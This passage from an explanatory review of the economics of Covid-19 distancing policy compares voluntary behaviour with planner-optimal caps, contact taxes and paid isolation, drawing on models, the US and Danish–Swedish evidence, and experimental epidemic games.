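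A cap cannot make people go out more, so it can reproduce only the second half of the planner's policy. Early in this epidemic, people are already too cautious, and a cap would make them more so. Later, when people relax too soon, the same cap could save lives.

Rodríguez describes the optimal policy as forcing people to become infected early on, which few governments would attempt. The case for it also looks weak outside the model, because a large early wave of a disease that kills 3% of those infected would probably overwhelm hospitals, and a vaccine could make the early infections unnecessary. The planner also maximises economic output, so a death counts only as lost production, about 25 years' worth at the 4% discount rate. Rodríguez acknowledges that the results depend on the parameters and that the model leaves out vaccines and hospital limits.

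### The date of the vaccine

How much an early cap is worth depends on the chance that a vaccine arrives before the infections it postpones.

Suppose that a 90-day cap does nothing except postpone the whole epidemic by 90 days, and that the epidemic would otherwise cost each person an expected 6,000 New Zealand dollars in illness. The vaccine is equally likely to arrive on any day, and the expected wait is T days. The chance that it arrives within a given 90 days is then 1 − e^(−90/T), and the cap prevents that share of infections:

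| Expected wait | Infections prevented | Saving per person | Highest daily cost at which the cap pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | $3,760 | $42 |
| 1 year | 22% | $1,310 | $15 |
| 10 years | 2.4% | $146 | $1.60 |
| 100 years | 0.2% | $15 | $0.16 |

Keeping infections level from the outset costs about 10 dollars per person per day when R0 is 1.5 and 26 dollars when it is 3, according to Plank and colleagues' cost formula. The cap would be worthwhile in both cases if a vaccine were three months away, but only at the lower R0 if it were a year away. If the wait were ten years, the cap would do more harm than good in both cases. The example ignores other benefits of delay, such as time to expand hospitals or improve treatment. It also doesn't apply to a country that can keep the disease out, as New Zealand did.

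People's own caution also changes with the vaccine date. *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2023) simulates a disease with an R0 of 4. With no vaccine, voluntary caution stretches the epidemic from about 10 infectious periods to about 50, or roughly eight months if each period lasts five days. If people know a vaccine will arrive after 100 periods, they behave as if there were none. If it will arrive before the epidemic would have ended, they reduce contact strongly, and the sooner it is due, the more they reduce it. The social optimum changes in a similar way.

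People also reduce their contact more when they are surer of when a vaccine will arrive, given the same expected date within the epidemic. This may be partly why Collard and colleagues found that private behaviour hardly responds to a vaccine expected in a year. In their model the vaccine is equally likely to arrive in any week, which is the vaguest kind of forecast considered by Schnyder and colleagues, who recommend publishing vaccine schedules as early and clearly as possible. If people responded as the model predicts, this would achieve some of a cap's intended effect without enforcement.

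### What a government can see and enforce

In Phelan and Toda's model, only some infected people learn that they are infected. The others cannot distinguish themselves from people who are still susceptible or who recovered without noticing. Everyone in this "unknown" group estimates their chance of still being susceptible from the state of the epidemic, then chooses how active to be. People who know they are infected or immune live normally. Phelan and Toda prove that an equilibrium exists in which people base their choices only on the current state of the epidemic.

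The planner can set one activity level for the unknown group, which Phelan and Toda call a lockdown, and another for diagnosed people, which they call quarantine. But the planner cannot pick out the infected people within the unknown group. There may also be a fixed chance at any moment that enforcement ends for good and people go back to choosing for themselves.

At one extreme, the planner controls behaviour only for a moment and takes the future course of the epidemic as given. If I_k and I_u are the shares of the population with known and unknown infections, the conditions for the best activity level a in the unknown group are:

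Private: u′(a) = K × (I_k + aI_u)

Planner: u′(a) = K × (I_k + 2aI_u)

K combines the transmission rate, the chance of being susceptible and the loss from infection. The planner counts unknown infections twice for the same reason as in the one-period game. If 1% of the population is infected, 40% of infections are known and everyone is living normally, the planner counts 60% more risk than an individual does. If every infection were known, the two conditions would be the same, because people in the unknown group could harm only themselves.

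Phelan and Toda conclude that a government that can enforce a lockdown only briefly will never want more activity than people choose for themselves, or less than half that amount. Their calculation holds fixed the numbers of people infected and immune, but a real lockdown of several weeks changes both by the time it ends, so the result doesn't prove that short caps are safe.

If a government can enforce its policy indefinitely, the best policy depends on how soon it expects a vaccine. If it expects one in about a year, the best lockdown starts before people would hold back on their own and continues long after they would have relaxed. If the expected wait is 100 years, the government wants people to be more active than they would choose to be before herd immunity and less active afterwards. Voluntary behaviour is almost the same in both cases, so observing it would not show whether an early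 cap will help or do harm.

Phelan and Toda then set the model's parameters to resemble Covid-19, with an R0 of 2.5 and a death rate of 0.27% among all infected people. Under free choice, the epidemic lowers welfare by the equivalent of permanently losing about 1.8% of activity. The best lockdown reduces that loss by less than a tenth. The model assumes that enforcement is free, but in a real lockdown its cost could easily exceed the gain. This is a pessimistic case, however, because diagnosed people continue to live normally. A cap on everybody would restrain them as well and might gain more.

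More testing can make things worse in this case. Infected people who don't know their status are as careful as everyone else who doesn't know theirs, but they stop being careful once they find out. Welfare therefore falls and deaths rise as the share of known infections increases, unless the government also gets diagnosed people to isolate.

### Taxing contact instead of limiting it

A tax can influence people whom a cap doesn't reach. In the earlier example with robust and vulnerable people, suppose that the government charges everybody 0.47 per unit of contact, which is the harm that one more unit does to others at the social optimum, and then returns the money:

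| | Contact, robust | Contact, vulnerable | Cost, robust | Cost, vulnerable | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.395 | 0.988 | 0.691 |
| Best cap | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.395 | 0.965 | 0.680 |
| Tax, each group gets back what it paid | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.366 | 0.953 | 0.660 |
| Tax, everybody gets the same refund | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.486 | 0.833 | 0.660 |

The tax reaches the social optimum, whereas the cap achieves only 37% of the possible saving. Whether the tax is fair depends on how it is refunded. If each group gets back what it paid, both groups are better off than with no policy. If everybody gets the same refund, the vulnerable gain a lot at the expense of robust people, who end up worse off than with no policy.

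Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2022), in *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity*, apply the same idea to a whole epidemic. The government adds a term to each person's daily utility,

ε × (k − R0),

where k is the person's contact, measured so that normal life equals R0, and ε can change over time. When ε is negative, people gain by having less contact than normal and pay for having more. When it is positive, the government is paying them to go out. If the policy costs nothing to run, some path of ε makes self-interested people behave exactly as the government wants, even if it considers infection more harmful than they do.

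In one simulation, the best policy first encourages contact and later discourages it, but a cap could only discourage it. Schnyder and colleagues compare this policy with Japan's "Go To" campaign, which promoted domestic tourism from July 2020 before the government replaced it with measures to promote distancing. The similarity doesn't show that the campaign was wise, since the model doesn't allow for a vaccine arriving during the epidemic.

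Running such a scheme costs something, because taxes distort markets and officials have to administer the payments and monitor behaviour. When Schnyder and colleagues include these costs, the government starts to discourage contact earlier but less sharply, and more people catch the disease than at the social optimum. They also model a hospital limit by making each infection more harmful once about 1% of the population is infected. If infections above this limit are very harmful, people sharply reduce contact on their own, and the policy, with its costs included, leaves them about as well off overall as no intervention would.

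As infections above the hospital limit become more harmful, the government's best policy switches abruptly from accepting a high peak to keeping infections near the limit, whereas the peak under free choice falls gradually. Near the switch, a small error in estimating the harm could lead a government to choose the wrong kind of policy. Schnyder and colleagues suggest, without giving figures, that Covid-19 may have been close to this point, which might help explain why governments responded so differently.

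In Aurell and colleagues' model, the regulator first announces a recommended contact level for each health status, a penalty for departing from it and a final payment. People then choose their own contact levels. The penalty applies to having less contact than recommended as well as more, but susceptible people may still go below the recommended level if they don't feel safe.

The public can also reject the scheme entirely if the average person's expected cost under it is above some threshold, so the regulator has to make the final payment large enough to prevent this. This gives consent more weight than most models do, although a scheme that is acceptable on average could still be a bad deal for those infected at the outset. The basic version also makes compliance look easier than it would be. Infected people follow the recommendation exactly because contact affects their costs only through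 the penalty, whereas real people would also lose wages and time with friends by reducing contact.

### Paying infected people to stay at home

Several of these problems arise because restrictions fall on people who aren't infected. In Fenichel's model, infected people should have contact with others only if they gain enough from it to compensate everyone else for the precautions it makes necessary.

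In Fenichel's main simulation, an infected person who isolates completely gives up the equivalent of about 5.5 normal days. If they live normally early in the epidemic, they infect about 2.5 others, who lose 11 normal days each, or about 28 in total. Other people would therefore gain by paying them to stay at home. Full compensation would cost everyone else the equivalent of about eight minutes of normal life each when one person in 1,000 is infected, as at the start of the simulation, and about 15 hours each when one in ten is. Sick pay and other support for isolation are therefore most affordable before many people are ill.

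Without such support, people may have strong reasons not to isolate, and Fenichel cites evidence that infected people do have such reasons. If the payment only makes up for what a person loses by isolating, it should not make others less careful about becoming infected, because catching the disease is as unpleasant as it was before the isolation rule. A larger payment could make them less careful.

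The choice between these policies depends partly on what a government can find out and enforce:

| | What the government needs to know | What it has to enforce | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on everybody | How much contact the population can safely have | That nobody goes above the limit, for example by closing venues | People who would otherwise have the most contact, including the immune |
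| Tax on contact | How much harm one more contact does to others at each date | Payment, which requires some record of people's contacts | People who cannot easily reduce their contact, unless refunds make up for it |
| Isolation with sick pay | Who is infected | That people stay at home and that claims are genuine | Taxpayers, and infected people if the payment is too small |

A cap's main advantage is probably that it needs the least information about individuals. Isolation also depends on people coming forward to be tested, which sick pay encourages and unpaid orders to stay at home discourage.

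Phelan and Toda find large gains from isolating diagnosed people, even when many infections go undetected. They assume that isolation cuts a person's activity to 40% of normal rather than to zero, because people can infect others before their symptoms appear. They also assume that the person loses no utility by isolating, as if sick pay compensated them fully. If 40% of infections are known, isolation lowers the reproduction number from 2.5 to about 1.9 without restricting anybody else. If all infections were known, the number would fall to 1 and the epidemic would hardly grow. If testing found more than 40% of infections but not all, isolation alone would not control the epidemic, but it could allow a looser or shorter cap.

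## Do people behave as the models assume?

Most of the models above assume that people cut contact without being ordered to, care only about their own risk and foresee the rest of the epidemic. Each assumption affects the case for a cap. If people did nothing without orders, the no-response outcome would be the right baseline. If they cared about others as much as about themselves, a planner would have little to correct. If they couldn't see ahead, they might be careful at the wrong time. There is strong evidence that people cut contact on their own, but they seem to be less selfish and much less far-sighted than the models assume.

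### Visits to American businesses

In the spring of 2020, American states and counties issued stay-at-home orders on different dates, and some issued none. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used these differences to estimate how much the orders contributed to the fall in consumer activity. They tracked visits to more than 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May, using location data from about 45 million mobile phones. They then compared similar businesses in the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns had a stay-at-home order but the Iowa towns across the river did not.

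Visits fell by about 60% overall, and the orders explain only 7 percentage points of this. In a cruder comparison that did not account for what was happening nearby at the same time, the orders would have appeared to cut visits roughly in half. Orders were issued and fear grew while infections were rising, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse.

Several details suggest that people were afraid of infection. Visits started to fall before most orders took effect. They fell further in counties with more Covid-19 deaths, and this response, taken at face value, would account for about half of the total fall. Customers also moved from busy stores to quieter ones in the same industry. Lifting the orders made little difference, as visits had dropped by 8% when governments imposed them and rose by 5% when governments repealed them. Self-interested people in the models behave in broadly the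 same way, and Farboodi and colleagues' free-choice model also reproduces the decline in US activity.

The estimate covers only stay-at-home orders. If earlier school closures or bans on large events kept customers away, that effect counts as part of the voluntary fall. The estimate is also based on visits to businesses, so it leaves out private gatherings and most workplaces.

Goolsbee and Syverson cite two studies that found larger effects. Gupta and colleagues attribute 60% of the fall in US employment to state distancing policies, but could not rule out that the fall began before the policies did. Coibion and colleagues found that lockdowns greatly reduced spending, but identified lockdowns by asking people whether they were under one. Neither study compares neighbouring places week by week, a method that greatly reduced the estimate in Goolsbee and Syverson's own data.

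### Spending in Denmark and Sweden

Denmark announced a lockdown on 11 March 2020, closing schools and much of the public sector, and a week later it closed shopping malls, hairdressers and nightclubs. Sweden relied mostly on advice. The two countries' outbreaks had started at about the same time. *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care* dates the hundredth case to 6 March in Sweden and 9 March in Denmark.

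Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues compared spending in Denmark and Sweden in *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020), using the bank records of about 860,000 people. They measured each day's spending against the same weekday a year earlier and adjusted for differences in age, sex and income between the two countries' customers. Between 11 March and 5 April, spending fell by 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden. If spending would have fallen equally in both countries without the Danish laws, those laws account for only 4 of the 29 percentage points.

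The difference between Denmark and Sweden varied widely by age. Among people under 30, spending fell by about 10 percentage points more in Denmark than in Sweden. Among those over 70, it fell by about 5 points less, even though the Danish laws had closed businesses that older people used. In their summary for ProMarket (2020), Sheridan and colleagues explain that the laws kept young people at home, which made it safer for older people to go out.

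The models of capped equilibria predict this pattern, and the Danish figures are some of the best evidence that it is real. But from 16 March the Swedish government specifically advised people over 70 to limit close contact, so part of the gap may be due to that advice rather than to their higher risk.

Sweden is an imperfect example of free choice because it imposed some rules as well as giving advice. It banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 11 March and more than 50 on 27 March, and it restricted restaurants to table service. Comparing Sweden with places that had strict laws therefore shows what those laws added to advice and a few mild rules, but not what people would have done without any government guidance.

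### Why a small effect of orders does not make free choice optimal

People who sharply cut their contact to protect themselves still put others at risk through their remaining contact. Syverson made this point to Chicago Booth, his university's business school, and saw a sound economic case for restrictions "above and beyond the amount people will restrict themselves".

A small difference in contact can also make a large difference to an epidemic. If visits to businesses are a good guide to contact in general, Goolsbee and Syverson's figures imply that contact fell to 40% of normal with orders and would have fallen to 47% without them. If transmission is proportional to the square of contact, as in Plank and colleagues' model, those 7 points reduce it by a further 28%. An epidemic in which each case would otherwise infect 1.2 others would then shrink, because each case would infect only 0.87.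 If transmission is proportional to contact itself, the reduction is 15% and the epidemic would keep growing very slowly.

Timing matters too. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, self-interested people eventually cut their activity about as much as the planner does, but too late to prevent the first wave. Comparing only the size of the cuts would therefore miss the benefit of the planner's earlier action.

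When people respond to an order in opposite directions, the average can hide its effect on those it restricts, as in the earlier example with robust and vulnerable people. The Danish average of 4 points likewise combines a large reduction in spending among the young with an increase among the old. Spending is also an incomplete guide to contact, since about a quarter of it was online.

Health outcomes in Denmark and Sweden differed much more than spending did. By August 2020, according to ProMarket, Denmark had had about 200 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and Sweden about 5,500. Sweden has nearly twice as many people, so its rate per person was around 15 times higher. Danish consumer spending had almost recovered by July, while Swedish spending was still depressed.

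The difference in deaths should not be credited entirely to the laws. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle*, which compares the two countries' policies up to October 2020, also reports more deaths and hospital admissions in Sweden, but describes the difficulty of determining how much of this was due to relying on advice. The spending estimates also cover less than four weeks, while the deaths built up over months.

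Andersson, in *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions*, is less favourable to strict rules. Using European data from 2020, he finds that people distanced themselves more where infections were high, that additional restrictions reduced excess deaths only slightly, and that their economic cost rose rapidly. This need not contradict the Danish result, because Denmark's restrictions were milder than those in Italy or Spain and the first restrictions may well be the most worthwhile. Comparisons across countries can also make restrictions look less useful than they are if governments impose the strictest ones where the outbreak is already worst.

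#### Effects that cross borders

Comparing neighbouring regions controls for many differences between them, but it works only if an order in one region does not affect the other. Suppose an order in one county reduces visits there by 20 points, and the news frightens people in the next county into cutting theirs by 13. The comparison would then estimate the order's effect at 7 points, although the order reduced visits by 20 points in one county and 13 in the other.

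The comparison can also overestimate the effect on total visits. If customers simply drive across the border, visits might fall by 3.5 points on one side and rise by 3.5 on the other. The comparison would again find an effect of 7 points, although total visits had not changed.

Goolsbee and Syverson checked whether customers had shifted their trips to other places or earlier dates. The average distance customers travelled didn't rise when orders began, and there was no rush to the shops in the week before. They conclude that their estimate of the orders' effect is, if anything, too high. That conclusion doesn't account for orders that change behaviour in the neighbouring county by alarming people there. It also leaves out the infections that an order prevents across the border. Both counties would benefit from that prevention, so a comparison between them wouldn't detect it.

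The same problem could affect the Scandinavian estimate. Swedish spending dropped at almost exactly the time Denmark announced its lockdown. The drop and the announcement may both have been responses to the spreading disease, but if the announcement itself alarmed Swedes, their spending is a less reliable guide to what Danes would have done without a lockdown.

### Concern for other people

Data on visits and spending can't easily separate fear for oneself from concern for others. Experiments can, at least in principle, because the researcher sets the payoff for each choice.

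In *The transmission game* (Woike, Hafenbrädl and colleagues, 2022), 700 Americans played an online game in groups of 100. Eight players in each group started infected, and nobody knew who they were. In each of 25 rounds, every player chose a safe action worth 8 points or a risky one worth 40, and the program then paired the players at random. An infected player passed the infection on with a probability of 5% if both had chosen the safe action, 15% if one had chosen the risky one and 25% if both had. Players who were still healthy at the end received £1 for every 200 points, and the rest lost all their points.

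If everybody always chooses the safe action, 23% end up infected and the average payoff is about 77p, compared with 98% and about 10p if everybody always takes the risk. Yet a player who always takes the risk can expect to earn more than one who never does, whatever the others do. The game therefore has the same conflict between private and common interest as the epidemic models.

People were far more careful than a player who cared only about their own expected earnings would be. Without intervention, they took the risk in about 40% of rounds. In the main study of 600 people, a quarter chose the safe action every time and only 12% always took the risk. Players who scored higher on a separate measure of concern for others took fewer risks, which suggests altruism was part of the reason. Dislike of risk also played a part, since players who took risks were more likely to end up with nothing.

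Woike and colleagues also tested five ways of encouraging caution, each with a group of 100:

| What players were given | Risky choices | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8% | 69.1% |
| The number of earlier players who had chosen the safe action | 45.8% | 72.8% |
| The number of infections in an earlier game | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| A simulator to try out before the game | 33.6% | 60.4% |
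| A demonstration of how one early infection spreads | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| A message asking them to choose the safe action | 18.6% | 43.3% |

The message worked best by a wide margin. After a longer explanation, it told players in every round to choose the safe action to protect their own bonus and other players' bonuses. It reduced risky choices by more than half, although players faced no penalty for ignoring it.

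This is encouraging for governments that rely on advice, but the experiment doesn't compare advice with a binding limit. It also can't show why people followed the message, since they may have wanted to protect others, feared losing their own money, or done as the experimenter asked. An online game lasts only minutes, and people might tire of such a message over several months.

*Modelling pandemic behaviour using an economic multiplayer game* (van Baal, Walasek and Hohwy, 2022) provides a cleaner test of concern for the group, because players in its game lose no points for catching the disease. The players were 134 people in Britain, in groups of up to 11. In each of 40 rounds, a player received 100 points and could give up to 40 of them to self-isolate, which made transmission less likely. Once six players were infected, the group went into lockdown for two rounds, and everyone lost 60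 or 90 points a round. Simulations showed that a player who cared only about their own points would never isolate.

Many players isolated anyway, and a costlier lockdown could make them isolate more. They tended to isolate more when they expected others to do so, but in most of the models people go out more when others stay at home, because going out is then safer. Real people may respond in both ways. If the tendency to follow others is stronger, a cap could make people more careful even when it doesn't restrict them.

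In contrast, Woike and colleagues found that telling players how many others had been careful did not make them more careful. This may be because the figures described strangers in an earlier game, whereas van Baal and colleagues asked players what they expected of their own group. People may also assume that others will do as they do, in which case their expectations would match their behaviour without causing it. Habits from outside the experiment may have influenced the British players too, since they took part in January 2021, during a national lockdown, and the game referred to Covid-19 by name.

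If people in a real epidemic are as considerate as many of these players, the loss from free choice is smaller than in the models. But some players in every experiment behaved selfishly, and the Danish and Swedish figures suggest that advice alone had less effect on young people. ProMarket's summary mentions their lower risk and weaker civic-mindedness as possible explanations.

### Caution beyond self-interest

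People can also protect themselves more than their own interest seems to require. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment* (Chen, Griffith and colleagues, 2013), two groups of 53 people played 45 rounds of a game in which they could catch a disease repeatedly. A healthy player earned 60 cents a round and an infected player 10 cents, and an infection lasted four rounds. Protection was completely effective for one round and cost 35 cents in one group and 45 cents in the other. Without it, the chance of infection was 0.8 times the share of players who were infected.

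Protection is hard to justify on these numbers. If 30% of players are infected and that share stays constant, an unprotected player has a 24% chance of infection, and each infection lowers later earnings by about $1.02. The expected loss is 24 cents, which is less than protection costs in either group. If nobody ever protected themselves, about 69% of players would be infected in the long run. Even then, a player who cared only about average earnings would do slightly better without protection.

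A substantial share of healthy players still paid for protection, and there were far fewer infections than there would have been otherwise. As the models predict, people protected themselves more when more players were infected, and they responded more strongly when protection was cheaper. Chen and colleagues base their conclusion about cost on just two epidemics, one per group, so chance events early in either could have affected it. The level of caution is also uncertain, because the program chose the risky action for anyone who didn't respond in time, and about a third of players responded less than 20% of the time.

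*Disease avoidance threatens social cohesion in a large-scale social networking experiment* describes a much larger experiment that rewarded its 2,879 participants for keeping up useful social connections and penalised them for becoming infected. Although the penalties were fairly low, participants focused mainly on avoiding infection, and even avoided healthy people who had infected contacts. Few caught the disease, but participants' social networks deteriorated. They had too little contact for a simpler reason than those in the models, which is that infection was easier to notice than the gradual loss of connections.

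Caution was much weaker in other experiments. In *Spontaneous social distancing in response to a simulated epidemic*, Kleczkowski, Maharaj and colleagues (2015) found that voluntary distancing substantially lowered the peak but reduced total infections only somewhat, and that the epidemic lasted longer. They note that in earlier simulations, moderate caution could be worse than none if it prolonged the epidemic without reducing its impact. The games support the idea that people respond to infection, but they don't show whether people generally respond too much or too little. That depends heavily on the stakes and on what the game draws attention to.

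### Looking ahead

Both a simulator and a demonstration of how infections spread made players in the transmission game more careful, which suggests that they had not foreseen the course of infections as the models assume. The demonstration was simpler and worked better than the simulator. Players who found the explanations hard to follow responded less.

People have particular difficulty with exponential growth, in which infections rise by the same proportion each round rather than the same number. Van Baal and colleagues designed their game so that players would give up the fewest points to avoid a lockdown if they isolated early, when few were infected. Players mostly waited until a lockdown was close, when giving up points to isolate was least likely to spare the group from one.

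About 15% of players in the transmission game took risks at first and then switched permanently to the safe action. Woike and colleagues suggest that some of them reacted to rising infections without having anticipated them, since the pattern was most common among players who watched the infections of an earlier game. But the pattern is also a good strategy for a selfish player, because few people are infected in the early rounds and a risk taken then is less dangerous. The players who followed it had the highest scores on a test of careful reasoning, so they may have understood the epidemic well and still done others more harm by spreading infection early.

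Past experience also seems to matter more than it should. Players in Chen and colleagues' game knew the formula for the chance of infection, yet those who had been infected more often while unprotected were more likely to protect themselves later, even at the same level of infection. When many people were infected, players became more careful as the game went on, but when few were, they grew tired of paying for protection. Such fatigue would be a problem for any planner who wants to keep infections low for a long time, because people would see little reason to keep protecting themselves.

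The models' predictions can still be useful if people have poor foresight. In Fenichel's simulations, people who looked only 12 days ahead did nearly as well as those with full foresight. Someone who reacts to today's infections will often behave much like someone who has worked out the epidemic's whole course. Their behaviour is likely to differ most before the first wave, when there are few infections to react to, or when a vaccine is on the way.

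### When only some people optimise

Buckley and Vladimirsky relax the assumption that everyone calculates their best response. In their model, only optimisers do so. Reckless people ignore the epidemic and always have their normal 5 contacts a day, and followers copy the average contact rate of susceptible people. For instance, if there are equal numbers of susceptible reckless people and susceptible optimisers, and the optimisers have 2 contacts a day, followers have 3.5. Optimisers take the behaviour of the other two groups into account. People may switch between types at random.

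With the same disease as in their earlier comparison, the peak depends on the mix:

| Population at the start | Switching between types | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|
| All optimisers | None | 27.0% |
| Half optimisers, half reckless | None | 37.8% |
| A quarter optimisers, a quarter followers, half reckless | None | 41.6% |
| Half optimisers, half reckless | Between these two types | 40.6% |
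| All optimisers | Between all three types | 38.3% |
| All reckless | None | 49.6% |

When half the population is reckless, the optimisers cut their contacts further around the peak, but this offsets little of the effect of the reckless half. The peak is almost exactly halfway between the peaks for all-reckless and all-optimising populations. Deaths are also close to halfway, at 1.7% of the population.

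Replacing half of these optimisers with followers raises deaths to 1.9% and removes about a third of the reduction in the peak. Followers are nearly as careless as reckless people at first, because most of the people they copy are reckless. They become more careful once many reckless people have caught the disease and the remaining susceptible people are mostly optimisers. This depends on the assumption that followers copy only susceptible people, which would be hard to do in practice.

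Inconsistent behaviour does as much damage as reckless behaviour. If everybody starts as an optimiser but switches to each of the other types at an average rate of once every 30 days, the epidemic's peak rises from 27% to 38.3%. The optimisers allow for the chance that they will become reckless later, but they can't prevent it.

In another version, people are more likely to give up being careful when they have been denying themselves contact. Great caution today makes optimisers more likely to become reckless tomorrow, so they are less careful in advance, and infections are higher from about day 15 to day 35. The model includes only people's current frustration, so it leaves out fatigue that builds up over months.

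All of these changes make free choice worse than in the standard model, which suggests that models with only optimisers understate how much a planner could gain. If reckless people obeyed a cap, it would affect them most because they have the most contact. Buckley and Vladimirsky do not test a cap, and they describe their model as mainly qualitative. Nobody has yet measured how many people belong to each type.

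### When people are unsure of their immunity or the end date

Optimisers may also lack information. Doebeli and Vladimirsky (2026), in *Partial health status observability and time horizon uncertainty*, consider a disease whose survivors lose their immunity suddenly, after 90 days on average, without noticing. Each person then has to estimate the chance, p, that they are still immune. It changes at the rate

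dp/dt = −γp + 3βI × c × p(1 − p),

where 1/γ is the average duration of immunity, c is the person's contact rate and 3 is the number of contacts an infected person has. The first term lowers p because immunity may have ended. The second raises it because someone who has had risky contacts without catching the disease has some evidence of being immune. The more contact they have had, the stronger this evidence is.

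The simulations last 300 days and give these results:

| | Peak share infected | Average share infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 60.0% | 18.7% | 3.18% |
| People know when they lose immunity | 31.2% | 8.2% | 2.47% |
| People have to estimate whether they are immune | 32.1% | 9.9% | 2.96% |

Uncertainty about immunity hardly changes the peak, because nearly everyone in the first wave knows that they have never been infected. The harm comes later, because for much of the epidemic people who have recovered remain at least 79% confident that they are immune, so they have a lot of contact. They are usually right, but those who have lost their immunity catch the disease again and pass it on. Voluntary caution reduces deaths by 0.71 percentage points when people know their status and by only 0.22 when they don't, so the uncertainty removes more than two thirds of the benefit.

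The result is different if immunity fades gradually and people know how much they have left. They become careful soon after recovering, and infections peak at only 14.7%. Deaths still reach 3.0%, because even recent survivors are partly vulnerable, compared with 6.4% if nobody changed their behaviour. People's knowledge of their immunity can therefore matter as much as their rationality. Telling people when their protection is likely to have worn off might achieve some of what a cap would.

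Doebeli and Vladimirsky also let people be unsure when a vaccine will end the epidemic. In one example, it arrives on either day 150 or day 300, and everybody knows the chance of each. Susceptible people become more careful as day 150 approaches, because infection in this model brings a period of immunity during which a person can live normally, and that immunity is worth little if a vaccine is about to make everyone safe. If day 150 passes with no vaccine, immunity becomes valuable again and contact jumps. The jump is larger if people were more confident of the early date.

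With five possible end dates and unobserved loss of immunity, infections peak at 28% instead of 32%, although a coarser numerical approximation may explain part of the difference. Doebeli and Vladimirsky cite evidence that real people also comply less with distancing advice when an epidemic lasts much longer than they expected. They note that fatigue is the obvious explanation, but that the renewed value of immunity may also be part of how people justify complying less. If a government announces a vaccine date and then misses it, contact could rebound for either reason.
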